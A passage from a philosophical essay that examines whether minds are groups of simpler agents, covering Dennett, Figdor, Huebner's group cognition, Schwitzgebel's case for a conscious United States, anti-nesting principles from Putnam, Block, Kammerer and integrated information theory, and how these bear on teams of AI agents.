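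Figdor thinks philosophers posit homunculi because the mind seems especially mysterious to them. Rotation doesn't seem mysterious, because we have all seen a spinning top and physicists have equations for determining what is rotating and what isn't. Psychologists now have equations for decisions too, such as Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model (1978). For example, someone might have to say quickly whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. In the model, a running total *x* starts between two boundaries, one for each answer. In every short interval *dt*, *x* changes by *v* × *dt* plus random noise, where the rate *v* is higher for a clearer picture. The person answers when *x* reaches a boundary. If the boundaries are close together, answers are fast and often wrong, and if they are far apart, answers are slower and more accurate. Real people show the same trade-off. In 2014 researchers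 applied the model to fruit flies to see whether a genetic flaw that also occurs in humans affected the flies' decisions. Figdor argues that we learn where such a model fits by experiment, whatever we may feel about flies. If it fits groups of neurons, we have reason to say that they decide.

That last step is open to doubt. The same equation describes a speck of dust drifting through water between two walls, and nobody thinks the speck is deciding anything. Satisfying the equations may not be enough for deciding, as it is for rotation. Figdor concedes that a good fit doesn't guarantee that "decide" means the same thing in the new case.

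Figdor's argument about the regress itself is stronger. Suppose that neurons predict in exactly the sense that people do, and that a biologist explains by chemistry how a neuron does it. No homunculus remains, and the explanation didn't need a series of less and less capable homunculi between the person and the chemistry. The regress will certainly stop if each homunculus is less capable than the one above it, but it will also stop if, at some level, we can explain how the thing works. This is what Figdor means when she calls modern homunculi idle. A psychologist can still find it useful to break a hard job into easier ones, and the face recogniser is hard to explain in any other way.

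### Dennett's change of mind

Dennett later came to think he had been wrong about the clerks, for a different reason. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) regrets the words "committee" and "machine" because they suggested a tidy bureaucracy in which everybody reports to somebody. That picture fit the computers of the time, where every circuit gets the electricity it needs however well it performs, and a scheduler gives out processing time in turn. Nothing in such a machine is at risk, and Dennett suspects this is why people feel a computer could never care about anything.

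Dennett now thinks of neurons as competing agents. A neuron is a cell, related to yeast, that needs energy and raw materials to survive. He believes that neurons compete for these, and that those with more influential connections win, receiving rewards such as dopamine that they use to gain more influence. He had therefore stopped the regress "at least one step too early", because below the clerks there were still agents of a kind. He does not think these agents are conscious, remarking that if single neurons are, "then so is athlete's foot". Unlike cancer cells, they also cooperate, since they compete to stay active and not to multiply. In his 2017 book, *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he placed the true automata one level further down, among the proteins and microtubules that do the mechanical work inside the cell.

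The 2008 essay reports no experiment, and the evidence for selfish neurons is indirect. Gessell and De Brigard, who both studied under Dennett, review findings that neurons are far more than switches. Some pass signals through direct junctions as well as synapses. Some release chemicals into the surrounding space and so affect whole circuits, and some may carry signals about more than one stimulus at a time. These findings show that neurons are complicated, but not that they want anything, since complicated systems such as the weather have no wants.

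Gessell and De Brigard are more interested in what follows if Dennett is right. In the original scheme, descriptions became less purposive at each lower level, and descriptions of neurons mentioned no purposes at all. If neurons do have purposes, they may not be the ones psychologists expect. A psychologist who analyzes memory from the top down expects to find encoders and retrievers. A neuroscientist who works from the bottom up might find a network whose function is to predict some property *P*, which is important to the network's operation but absent from the psychologist's account of memory. It would then be unclear what a brain scan taken during a memory test had measured. The two descriptions might not match cleanly, or they might match in several contradictory ways.

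They present this as a possibility but give no actual case of it, and the example of companies suggests that it needn't be fatal. An accountant's wish to be home by six doesn't appear on the firm's organisation chart, but the accounts still get done because his contract and salary connect what he wants with what the firm needs. A full explanation of the firm would have to describe that connection as well as the chart. Dennett's revision likewise requires neuroscientists to describe such a connection in the brain, and he guesses that it works through the chemistry of reward.

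### Simpler parts and equal parts

We can compare a person with a group by taking both apart. A firm's payroll department can do less than the firm, and a clerk's duties are simpler than the department's, but the clerk himself can do many things that neither the department nor the firm can, such as see a joke or fall in love. Ability decreases as we go down from the firm until we reach the employees, where it rises sharply, whereas it never increases as we go down from the face recogniser. If homuncular functionalists are right that the whole mind is like the face recogniser, then it can be explained in terms of workers without being a group of minds. A research system in which one AI agent instructs several others resembles the firm in this respect, because each of its workers is a language model that can read, plan and write.

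A mind could still contain agents. If Johnson is wrong and the homunculi on Dennett's first level are parts at all, they are subagents by any ordinary definition, because they have purposes, information and strategies. Figdor's view, if true, wouldn't make a person a crowd. She denies that neurons are little men, and her claim concerns one ability at a time. Even if groups of neurons decide between two options exactly as people do, they can't hold a conversation or regret their choice. Similarly, a planet's atomic nuclei rotate, but that doesn't make the planet a cluster of planets.

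If a person had a part that matched the whole person in most respects, it would be fair to say that there were two people there. Freud's unconscious comes closer to this than anything in cognitive science, since it was complex enough to produce behaviour that the person couldn't explain. Joseph Margolis used it in 1980 to argue that an explanation may appeal to a part that isn't simple, and Figdor adds that those who rejected Freud did not do so because the part was too clever.

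Dennett's neurons are a harder case because they have interests of their own, which makes them more like employees than boxes on a flow chart. In almost every other respect, a neuron is far less sophisticated than the person it belongs to. On this account, a person is a collective of cells, roughly as an ant colony is a collective of ants, but not a collective of minds.

An ant colony can do what no ant can, and its members are much simpler than it is, but we still call it a group. Bennett and Hacker have a reason for treating the woman who remembers her keys differently, since on their view she remembers and no part of her does. Homuncular functionalists can't give that reason, because they have described her parts as workers from the beginning. They can say that her parts are simpler than she is, but that is equally true of the colony, so it doesn't by itself distinguish her from a group.

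## The view that minds and groups are the same kind of thing

A woman and an ant colony both consist of parts much simpler than themselves. One response is to stop looking for a difference in kind between them. On this view, a human mind is a system of coordinated specialists, and a group organised the same way counts as a mind just as much.

The comparison is much older than cognitive science. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates looks for justice in a city before he looks for it in a person, because it should be easier to see on a larger scale. His city has rulers, soldiers and producers, and he argues that the soul has matching parts: reason, spirit (the part that gets angry or ashamed) and appetite. He reasons that nothing can pull towards a drink and away from it at the same time and in the same respect, so a thirsty man who holds himself back must have one part that wants to drink and another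 that forbids it. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume compared the soul to a commonwealth to explain how a person can change and still be the same person, just as a commonwealth can remain the same one while its members and even its laws change.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie modeled the conflict mathematically. He argued that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* is worth about *A*/(1 + *kD*) now. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and someone values a late party at 60 and feeling rested the next day at 100. Ten days before the party, it is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and feeling rested is worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so she plans an early night. On the evening itself, the party is worth 60 and feeling rested only 50, so she goes out. Ainslie treats the two preferences as interests that have to bargain, like people who can't get away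 from each other. In his account, the long-range interest can't simply overrule the short-range one, but it can put more than one night's rest at stake by treating tonight's choice as a precedent for every later party.

All three writers used groups to explain persons. The philosopher Bryce Huebner argues in the other direction, from what we know about persons to the conclusion that some groups have minds.

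### Huebner's argument

Huebner's first premise is that we have the same kind of evidence for some groups' mental states as for those of animals and people. In *Distributing cognition* (2008), the dissertation that preceded his book *Macrocognition* (2014), he begins with his cat, Nutmeg, who paws at his face when her bowl is empty. He infers that she wants food because that best explains her behaviour. People explain companies' behaviour in the same way, for example when they say that Hewlett-Packard believed a deal with Yahoo was the right answer to Dell's deal with Google.

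Huebner knows that such explanations aren't enough, since people also say that a thermostat "thinks" it is colder than it is, and that a night in the freezer makes grass seeds think winter is over. He therefore needs a second premise, that a real mind has a certain kind of internal organisation. Deborah Tollefsen's review of *Macrocognition* describes this organisation as many specialised subsystems, put together haphazardly by evolution, that each process a narrow range of information and pass on the results. This comes close to massive modularity. As in Dennett's scheme, the smallest subsystems are simple enough for switches to replace.

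The third premise is that having a mind depends on the organisation of the parts, whatever they are made of. It follows that any system with that organisation, and with behaviour that is flexible, goal-directed and predictable from beliefs and desires, has a mind for the same reason we do.

The last premise is that some actual groups qualify. Huebner sets three conditions for qualifying. First, the group must contain a variety of routines, each dedicated to one computational task. Second, people and their instruments must carry out these routines, and the results must combine through local links between them. Third, each link must have a "trading-language", a shared code that lets one specialist build on another's results without repeating the work behind them.

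His best-known example comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on a US navy ship in the 1980s. Olle Blomberg explains the procedure in another review of *Macrocognition*. Near land, a team of about five had to fix the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors each sighted a landmark through a telescopic device and reported its direction by telephone. A third wrote the directions in a log, and a fourth, the plotter, drew a line on the chart for each. If a lighthouse is due north and a church tower due east, the ship is where a line south from the lighthouse meets a line west from the tower. Hutchins observed that each step was trivial for the person who did it, but together the steps computed the position.

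### Groups that fail

Huebner also lists cases where we should not posit a group mind. One is an organisation that exists to carry out the intentions of a few powerful people. According to Bill Wringe, who also reviewed *Macrocognition*, Huebner puts the Manhattan Project in this category because its structure served the goals of its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. Another is a collective whose behaviour results from each member following simple rules, such as termites building a nest or drivers in a traffic jam.

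Huebner also excludes groups whose members already have the ability in question, if the group's computations are no more sophisticated than theirs. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, traders quickly sold shares in four companies that had helped to build and launch it. Shares in three of them steadied during the day, while Morton Thiokol's kept falling. The journalist James Surowiecki wrote that the market had judged Thiokol responsible. Huebner argues that individual traders made that judgement and the market only added their judgements up.

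The same rule excludes the court, which is the kind of group that List and Pettit count as an agent. Blomberg gives a standard example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The first thinks there was a valid contract but the defendant did not breach it. The second thinks the defendant's conduct would have been a breach, but there was no contract. The third thinks there was a contract and the defendant breached it. If they vote on liability, the defendant wins two to one, although a majority thinks there was a contract and a majority thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached it. If the court instead votes on those two points and infers the verdict from the results, it finds the defendant liable, although two of its three members disagree. List and Pettit think a group that reasons this way is an agent in its own right. Huebner disagrees,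 because any one of the judges can draw the same inference.

Huebner's view has the awkward result that a court, which can give reasons for its rulings and stick to them, has no mind, while a navigation team, which can explain itself only through its members, has one. Blomberg suspects that Huebner is partly answering a different question from List and Pettit, and that a corporation could be morally responsible for what it does without having the architecture of a mind.

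Huebner thinks few groups qualify as minds. A honeybee colony has what he calls a minimal mind, because a forager's dance both indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there, and the colony can't hold beliefs apart from such prompts to act. Crime scene investigators come closer to a full mind, and Huebner tentatively suggests that particle physicists at CERN may come closer still. He thinks molecular biologists organise their collaborations differently and don't qualify.

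### Both or neither

The philosopher Robert Rupert objects that group minds are superfluous. If the beliefs and actions of Microsoft's employees explain everything Microsoft does, we gain nothing by also attributing a belief to the company. Huebner replies that the same reasoning would eliminate individuals' beliefs, since neural subsystems explain what individuals do. Rupert considers this reply himself in *Against Group Cognitive States*.

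Huebner also answers the natural objection that the plotter represents the ship's position and the team doesn't. He distinguishes a recording from a representation. A word processor records keystrokes but does nothing with what they mean, whereas a representation has a consumer, another part of the system that uses it. He imagines a coffee company whose researchers find that the public thinks its shops are overpriced and full of hipsters. They send charts to the planners, who draft a marketing campaign for the board to accept or reject. One part of the company uses what another part produces, much as the brain's systems for fear use the output of vision.

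Huebner points out that our senses, like sailors and researchers, each respond to the world in their own way. Suppose a hiker at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, where the air is 118°F, jumps into a 42°F river. All the hiker's cold receptors fire wildly, but a few minutes later the water feels pleasant. The hiker manages well enough even though the receptors respond to changes that matter to the body and don't measure the temperature.

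These replies are strong against anyone who explains people by their subsystems but refuses to explain groups in the same way. They don't show that a team has a mind like a person's. Blomberg observes that, on Huebner's argument, the navigation team is a cognitive system in the same sense as a bee colony or the part of the brain that recognises faces. The lines on the chart could mean to the team what they mean to the plotter only if the team itself were sensitive to the standards that make a chart right or wrong. Tollefsen is more hopeful, because she thinks our practice of holding groups responsible already separates those with a unified point of view from those without one. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, an article about similar arguments, is much harsher and concludes that careful reflection on the examples establishes nothing of substance.

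A defender of this view could make the weaker claim, examined by Rupert (2019), that the states of groups and individuals belong to different species within a broader mental kind. Minds and groups would then be the same kind of thing only in the sense that whales and mice are both mammals, and we would still want to know how the species differ.

### Is the United States conscious?

Huebner doesn't think a mind has to be conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues directly for group consciousness. He aims his argument at materialists, who think people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. He expects materialists to agree that rabbits are conscious, because their brains are much like ours, and that intelligent aliens who talk and act like us would be conscious whatever their bodies were like.

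He then imagines two alien species. The supersquids of Sirius keep most of their brains in a thousand detachable tentacles, which exchange light signals so fast that the animal thinks as one even when its tentacles are hunting far apart. If they are conscious, a conscious being doesn't have to be in one piece. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, converse well and enjoy Shakespeare, but ten million insects in their heads and humps do the work of neurons, and no single insect understands Shakespeare. If they are conscious, a conscious being can be made of other animals. Schwitzgebel adds a species related to the supersquids that is only as intelligent as a rabbit. He thinks a materialist who accepts that all of these are conscious has little reason left to rule out a conscious being of low intelligence made of separate people.

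Schwitzgebel offers the United States as a real example. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. The country has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of the stimulation of those cells counts as information from other people, the country also has 100 trillion connections (300 million × 100 million ÷ 300). The estimate is generous, because neighbouring cells in the eye mostly respond to the same thing, and Schwitzgebel concedes that very little of the information gets past attention. But a much lower total could still compare with the brain of a mouse, which has fewer than 100 million neurons. He also thinks that the country responds to its surroundings at least as intelligently as a small mammal. Its army goes around mountains instead of crashing into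 them, its Census Bureau counts the people who make it up, and its State Department announces its positions on foreign affairs.

David Chalmers suggested a reply to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. The country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. Similarly, a mammoth steered by two little people chatting in its hump would not seem to have a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that 300 million people exchange far more information than two, and that a rabbit's abilities also come mostly from its subsystems. For example, its visual system may spot a snake by itself and then alert the rest of the animal. The point about rabbits is fair, but a rabbit's visual system can do much less than a rabbit, whereas the diplomat who drafts the country's position has other abilities too.

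The argument also seems weak where it combines the cases of rabbits and aliens. We would believe that antheads are conscious because they tell us about their experiences, and we believe that rabbits are conscious because their brains resemble ours. Even the rabbit-like aliens have intelligent relatives who can describe their own experiences. The United States doesn't have a brain like ours and has never described any experiences of its own.

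Schwitzgebel considers other ways to avoid the conclusion that the country is conscious, such as holding that nothing is conscious, that only users of language are, or that consciousness requires neurons. He replies to the last that its defenders must say what is special about neurons, and that the features they name tend to be ones the country shares. Other philosophers deny that a conscious being can have conscious beings as parts. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe the country is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a better criterion, or a reason to distrust grand theories of mind.

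### Reasoning as conversation

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the comparison to AI, starting with a single model. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Evans and colleagues report that in two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this working reads like a debate in which different perspectives question, check and reconcile one another's claims, which they call a "society of thought". They say that this kind of conversation increases when developers reward a model only for correct answers, even though nobody trained the models to do it, and that it makes their reasoning more accurate.

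They find the same pattern between models. An agent with a hard task can copy itself, give each copy a subtask and recombine the results. They imagine that one of the perspectives inside an agent's reasoning could start its own society when it can't solve a problem alone, and that this society would dissolve once the problem was solved. On this picture, it makes little difference whether a discussion happens inside one model's reasoning or among several agents. They think human intelligence also developed socially. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

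Evans and colleagues compare training a model on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and they doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would therefore put as much effort into institutions as into the agents themselves. These institutions would resemble a courtroom, which works no matter who serves as judge, attorney and jury.

Their essay is a short manifesto, and its evidence about single models comes from a study that two of them co-wrote. The study may well show that writing out a debate helps a model reason, but that would not by itself mean that the debate has several participants, because a novelist can write a convincing quarrel alone.

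### Two different conclusions

Huebner and Schwitzgebel conclude that some groups are minds. Evans and colleagues come closer to saying that every individual is just a group, writing that human intelligence is already "a collective property, not an individual one". They don't expect the society of people and AI agents to become a mind, and compare its growth to a city's.

To show that some groups are minds, we need a condition that is sufficient for having a mind, whatever the parts are, and at least one group that meets it. The argument doesn't depend on whether a person's parts are agents. If Huebner is right about the navigation team, the team has a mind and the sailors still have their own. An anthead with its own stream of experience would likewise be more than a collection of insects.

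The claim that no individual is more than a group requires two stronger premises. One is that a person's parts are themselves agents, because otherwise "group" only means a thing with parts, which would include a bicycle. The other is that people have no further feature, such as consciousness or a special kind of unity, that groups must lack. Huebner's argument establishes neither premise. He treats persons as built out of switches, and he denies that groups have minds in many cases where the members are already as capable as the whole.

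The reply to Rupert doesn't settle the matter either, since it shows at most that group beliefs and individual beliefs are equally superfluous or equally real. Someone could accept Rupert's reasoning for both and say that a person's beliefs are just a convenient summary of what her parts do. On that view, an individual is no more than a group, and groups don't have minds.

### Does every crowd become an agent?

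Critics worry that the parity view makes any crowd an agent. It would if an agent were anything that people naturally describe as having goals. Huebner cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed volunteers a film of simple moving shapes. Most of the volunteers described the shapes as acting on purpose. In 1999 Paul Bloom and Csaba Veres got similar descriptions of whole clusters of shapes, such as "the blue circles tried to stop the green triangles". People evidently see purposes in groups very easily, so seeing them is poor evidence that the groups have them.

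This is why Huebner's exclusions matter. In 2008 he still listed flocks and rioting crowds among the collectives that interested him, but in his later book he excludes behaviour that results from individuals following simple rules, which rules out flocks and probably most riots. Schwitzgebel rules out less. He thinks that two people in constant conversation are too few and exchange too little to be conscious as a group, but he says he doesn't know whether Exxon-Mobil or an aircraft carrier is conscious if the United States is.

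Huebner's rules also exclude most versions of the phone assistant. Self-consistency, which keeps the answer one model gives most often, resembles the stock market. A lead agent and the agents it instructs resemble Oppenheimer and his scientists. Huebner would probably say that such a system has no mind beyond those of its members, if they have any.

Wringe thinks that rules like these may be too strict for practical purposes. Someone dealing with the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Oak Ridge might sensibly treat it as an agent, even if Oppenheimer's goals explained everything it did. The FBI would have a similar reason to treat the household assistant and its seventeen copies as one agent, whether or not they share a mind.

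## The view that a mind cannot have minds as parts

On one family of views, nothing with minds as parts can itself be a mind, so if the household assistant and its seventeen copies each have a mind, they can't also share one. Schwitzgebel calls such rules anti-nesting principles. According to them, a nation isn't conscious, however well its people work together, because the people are conscious. A person can be conscious, since her neurons presumably aren't. To apply most versions, we need to know only what the parts are like and what they do for the whole, not how closely they work together.

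### Putnam's condition

Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), treated an organism as a machine with a table of instructions. For each combination of state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. Putnam proposed that an organism can feel pain if it has the right kind of table, and that it is in pain when its senses supply certain inputs. He didn't say exactly what kind of table this was, but thought the organism would need something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to the body.

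The same table can describe machines made of very different materials, so on this theory an octopus can feel pain even though its brain is unlike ours. A swarm of bees might feel pain too, if the swarm as a whole fitted a suitable table. To rule this out, Putnam added the condition that no organism able to feel pain divides into parts that each have a table of the right kind. A bee probably has preferences and can learn, so the swarm doesn't qualify. Putnam gave no other reason for the condition. Schwitzgebel complains that Putnam never explained why a swarm couldn't feel pain, or why swarms couldn't evolve into something that does.

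### The robot and the nation of China

Ned Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), described two systems that a theory like Putnam's would count as minds if it lacked this condition. One is a robot that looks like you from the outside. In its head, nerves from the senses light up lamps, buttons control the muscles, and a card on the wall shows the current state. A crowd of little men watch the lamps and the card and press the buttons. One man's job is to wait until the card reads G and lamp 17 is on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. Together the men carry out a table of such rules that describes you, so the robot winces and complains as you would.

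If pain depends only on the machine table, the robot feels the same pains you do. Block doubts that it feels anything, so he also doubts that the right functional organisation is enough for felt experience. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for how experiences feel.

In his other case, the population of China replaces the little men for an hour. A billion people receive two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display the card to everyone. Block adds this version because a billion men couldn't fit into a head, whereas the Chinese system isn't obviously physically impossible. He expects the objection that it would think too slowly, and answers that we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and we wouldn't deny them minds for being slow.

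Both cases rely on the reader's intuition, and Block admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel pain than a crowd of little men. But he points out that we know brains can feel, because we have them. We don't know this about the robot, and we can explain its screams without supposing that it is in pain, since somebody designed it to scream when we would.

### A body of tiny people

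Putnam's condition seems to let functionalists exclude the robot and the Chinese system, since both have people as parts. Block calls the condition ad hoc and shows that it is hard to state properly. If it excludes only things whose parts *all* have the organisation of a sentient being, it doesn't exclude the robot, because the robot's arms and legs lack that organisation. If it excludes anything with even one such part, it implies that a pregnant woman whose fetus is sentient can't feel pain. The best version excludes a whole only if such parts play a crucial role in giving it its organisation. This excludes the robot but not the pregnant woman.

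In Block's counterexample to this version, people much smaller than our electrons live in a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible. They build ships that behave exactly like electrons, protons and our other elementary particles, and fly them in formation to make oxygen and carbon. A traveller, unaware of this, settles there, eats plants grown from these materials and breathes the air. After a few years, her body consists mostly of tiny ships with crews. The crews are crucial, since her brain would fall apart if they stopped flying. Yet the chemistry of her synapses is the same as before, and Block thinks she would feel pain exactly as she used to.

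Putnam could reply that he offered an empirical hypothesis, and that matter in our universe isn't like that. This would save the hypothesis but leave the condition unjustified. If having parts with minds doesn't by itself prevent the whole from having one, we need to know what does. Block suggests that it depends on how the parts' minds contribute to the working of the whole.

Schwitzgebel's antheads, mammoth-like aliens with insects for neurons, raise the same problem, and he makes it worse by imagining how such a creature might evolve. He starts with a rabbit-like animal whose detachable limbs do its thinking. Over many generations, the limbs evolve to feed themselves, the central body shrinks until its only function is reproduction, and the limbs move into a walking hive. If the limbs gradually acquire minds, then on Putnam's condition the animal must lose its own at some point, even if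 it behaves as it did before.

### The exclusion postulate

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also rules out nested minds, but by measuring integration. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that every experience has definite borders. When someone wakes up in her bedroom, her experience includes the whole scene in front of her but not the wall behind her head. They infer that whatever produces the experience must also have definite borders.

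To find conscious systems, integrated information theory assigns a number, φ, to every set of units in a system. The calculation starts with how strongly the set's present state constrains its own previous and next states. φ is the amount of that constraint that would disappear if we cut the set into parts where the loss is smallest. According to the exclusion postulate, the set with the highest φ is conscious and every set that overlaps with it is not. In one example of three connected units, two of them score 0.17 together, all three score 0.13, and one of the pair scores 0.06 alone. The pair therefore counts as conscious, and the trio and the single unit don't.

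*Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives a reason for allowing only one of several overlapping sets to exist as a conscious system. If they all did, the theory would multiply the same causal power "for free", as if a shop credited one sale to both the cashier and the branch and then added the two together.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the postulate to two people having a conversation. The pair forms an integrated system, because each person affects the other, but its integrated information is far below that of either brain. So there are two experiences and no third one that belongs to the pair. They draw the same conclusion about the citizens of the United States. However, they predict that if a future device connected two brains so well that their joint value exceeded each brain's own, a single new mind would replace both. In this theory, having conscious members doesn't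 by itself prevent a group from being conscious, but the members keep their own minds only while the links between them are weak.

Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe. Suppose a country holds an election with so many ballot measures, organised in the right way, that its integrated information almost exceeds that of a voter's brain. On Tononi's theory, one more postal vote could then make every voter unconscious, though they would all go on talking as before. Schwitzgebel also wonders why Tononi finds group consciousness absurd, when his theory implies that a light sensor wired to a single bit of memory has a tiny amount of experience.

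Tononi and Koch could accept the sudden change, since they think consciousness changes abruptly in other cases too. Exclusion is harder for them to support with evidence. They cite experiments in which the brain's response to a magnetic pulse becomes simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, which supports a connection between integration and consciousness. But those experiments can't show whether a less integrated system that overlaps with the brain, such as a pair of people talking, has some faint experience that it can't report.

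### Kammerer's exception

François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, tries to keep what is plausible in Putnam's condition without its strange results. He assumes that the right functional organisation is normally enough for a conscious state. But a whole with that organisation lacks the state if it depends on having a part whose role requires that part to have conscious thoughts or feelings about the whole.

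The United States falls under the exception because its citizens have ideas about what the country is and should do, and it couldn't hold elections or fight wars without those ideas. Antheads don't fall under it, because no insect has any idea of the mammoth and a neuron could do the insect's job. The space traveller should also fall outside it, since ordinary electrons would do just as well as the crews. The principle also applies to single mental states. Kammerer imagines tiny organisms that take over the work of some of his neurons and make him talk about a theorem far too difficult for him. Under the principle, he would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem, but his other experiences would continue.

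Kammerer's principle also seems not to rule out Block's original cases. The little man who waits for lamp 17 needs no concept of the robot, and a switch could replace him. The same is true of someone in China with a radio. A functionalist who adopts the principle may therefore have to accept that the robot feels pain, the conclusion Putnam's condition was meant to avoid.

Kammerer justifies the exception by appealing to simplicity. We don't think a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer's mind already explains its movements, and he argues that we likewise shouldn't add a national mind if the citizens' minds explain what the nation does. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) gives much the same reply that Huebner gives Rupert, which is that this reasoning could also rule out human minds. Schwitzgebel adds that the group explanation is often simpler. For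 example, an army may have landed at one beach because that beach offered the clearest path to the capital, and an explanation that covered every sergeant's motives would be far longer.

He also attacks the word "requires" with a story about Leo, who looks after video feeds from a deep-sea trench. Leo unknowingly belongs to a conscious group that sees the trench through them. On Tuesday he learns about the group and carries on working. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight. His thought about the group is now required, so the group no longer consciously sees the trench. On Thursday he feels better and the group's sight returns, although the feeds never changed.

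Kammerer could insist that a role requires conscious thought only if nothing unconscious could play it. But as the homuncular functionalists argued, any job may divide into steps simple enough for a switch to perform. In that case no role would meet the standard, and the United States would be conscious after all. Kammerer answers the charge that his principle is arbitrary by saying that we can ask of any theory why consciousness accompanies one physical state and not another. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a part's thoughts *about the whole* should be the ones that matter.

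### Agents inside agents

All these principles concern consciousness, and a similar ban on agents with agents as parts would be much harder to defend. List and Pettit count both companies and their employees as agents. Anyone who thinks that no agent can contain agents must deny that companies are agents, as Velasquez does, or find a stricter definition of agency. Companies don't provide such a counterexample to a ban on nested consciousness, because we have no comparable evidence that a company feels anything. On Kammerer's view, a company could want to expand without having any conscious experience.

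A rule that no agent can have agents as parts would also apply to individual people. If Builder and Wrecker, two parts of the child's mind in Minsky's example, could really bargain with each other, then under this rule they would be agents and the child would not. Jørgensen and colleagues mention the opposite conclusion, that if minds consist of agents, no single level is the true level of agency.

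A team of AI systems could therefore be one agent whether or not the team is conscious. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that group agency may easily emerge if AI systems specialise and then have to cooperate. *Just aware enough* (2026) notes that some writers want the law to treat AI systems as group agents, like corporations, but cautions that treating every collection of AI components as one agent may obscure important differences.

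### One network and a team

If a single dense network has no parts with minds, neither Putnam's condition nor Kammerer's exception prevents it from being conscious. But they give us no reason to think it is, since a toaster has no parts with minds either. That depends on whether the network has the right organisation. Tononi and Koch would deny that it is conscious on other grounds. They hold that a network in which signals travel only forward has no integrated information. A language model does feed each new token back into itself, but they apply their theory to the hardware, and they suspect that an ordinary computer breaks down into many tiny systems with next to no experience.

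To apply an anti-nesting principle to a team of AI agents, we first have to know whether its members are conscious. If the lead agent in a research system consciously thinks about the team while it plans the work, and the team couldn't function without such planning, then on Kammerer's principle the team has no conscious plan of its own. If none of the members is conscious, the principle doesn't apply, and the team could still be conscious. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that machine consciousness belongs to groups of models that exchange imperfect messages, not to the individual models. An anti-nesting principle neither counts against this conjecture nor supports it.

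Suppose such a team is conscious, and an engineer replaces its members with conscious ones that send exactly the same messages. On Putnam's condition, the team stops being conscious if the new members also have the right kind of table. On Kammerer's, it stays conscious, because the old members did the same work without conscious thought.

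## The view that integration separates an individual from a group

Putnam's condition and Kammerer's exception concern what the parts of a system are and what they think about. Another way to tell an individual from a group is to look at how the parts are connected. On this view, a person can consist of many workers, as Minsky held, and some of them can even have goals of their own. She is still one individual because her parts depend on one another in nearly everything they do, whereas the members of a group mostly act independently.

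Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence matters. Some look at structure, meaning how much the parts exchange or how regularly they work together. Others look at action, and think parts form one agent when they have to act as one or are committed to a single consistent point of view.

### Rooms and cubicles

The structural approach goes back to Herbert Simon's *The architecture of complexity* (1962). Simon, who had helped write the General Problem Solver, imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles.

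Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. The cubicles in one room start at 28 and 20 degrees, and those in the other at 20 and 12. A partition separates the two cubicles in each room. The warmer cubicle in each room shares a wall with the warmer one next door, and the cooler cubicles share a wall in the same way. Each hour, a cubicle's temperature moves toward that of the other cubicle in its room by a quarter of the difference between them, but toward that of the cubicle across the wall by only 0.5% of the difference. The gap within each room therefore halves every hour, falling from 8 degrees to 0.03 in eight hours. The gap between the rooms' averages shrinks by only 1% an hour, so it is still 7.4 degrees after eight hours and takes two weeks to fall to about 0.3.

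Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run, each room settles down almost as if the other weren't there. In the long run, the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer in each room is enough to track them. He thought firms were similar because two people in one department usually deal with each other more than with people elsewhere. He also expected most complex things to have this structure, because they evolve faster from parts that are already stable. Such parts can outlast the whole, as when Alexander the Great died and his empire broke up into some of the large pieces that had gone into it. An employee can also outlast her firm, but Minsky's Grasp agent is useless without Move and See.

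This method finds the parts of a system by listing how strongly each pair of elements interacts, choosing a threshold ε, and treating every link weaker than ε as a boundary. The links in the building have strengths of 0.25 and 0.005. If ε is 0.01, we get two rooms. If it is 0.3, we get four cubicles, and if it is 0.001, the whole building is one thing. Simon did the same with chemical bonds. Covalent bonds, which hold a molecule together, have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, and hydrogen bonds about 10. With ε just below the covalent energy, a substance divides into its molecules. We choose ε, but if a substance has no bonds of intermediate strength, any value between 10 and 80 gives the same molecules.

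Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, thought the paper was a little optimistic. Complex systems have links that cut across the hierarchy, and because these links have nonlinear effects, even a weak one may matter a great deal. In a firm, one remark from the finance director to the chief executive may affect the company more than a year of departmental meetings. Cilliers suggested that such systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time.

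### The road to San Jose

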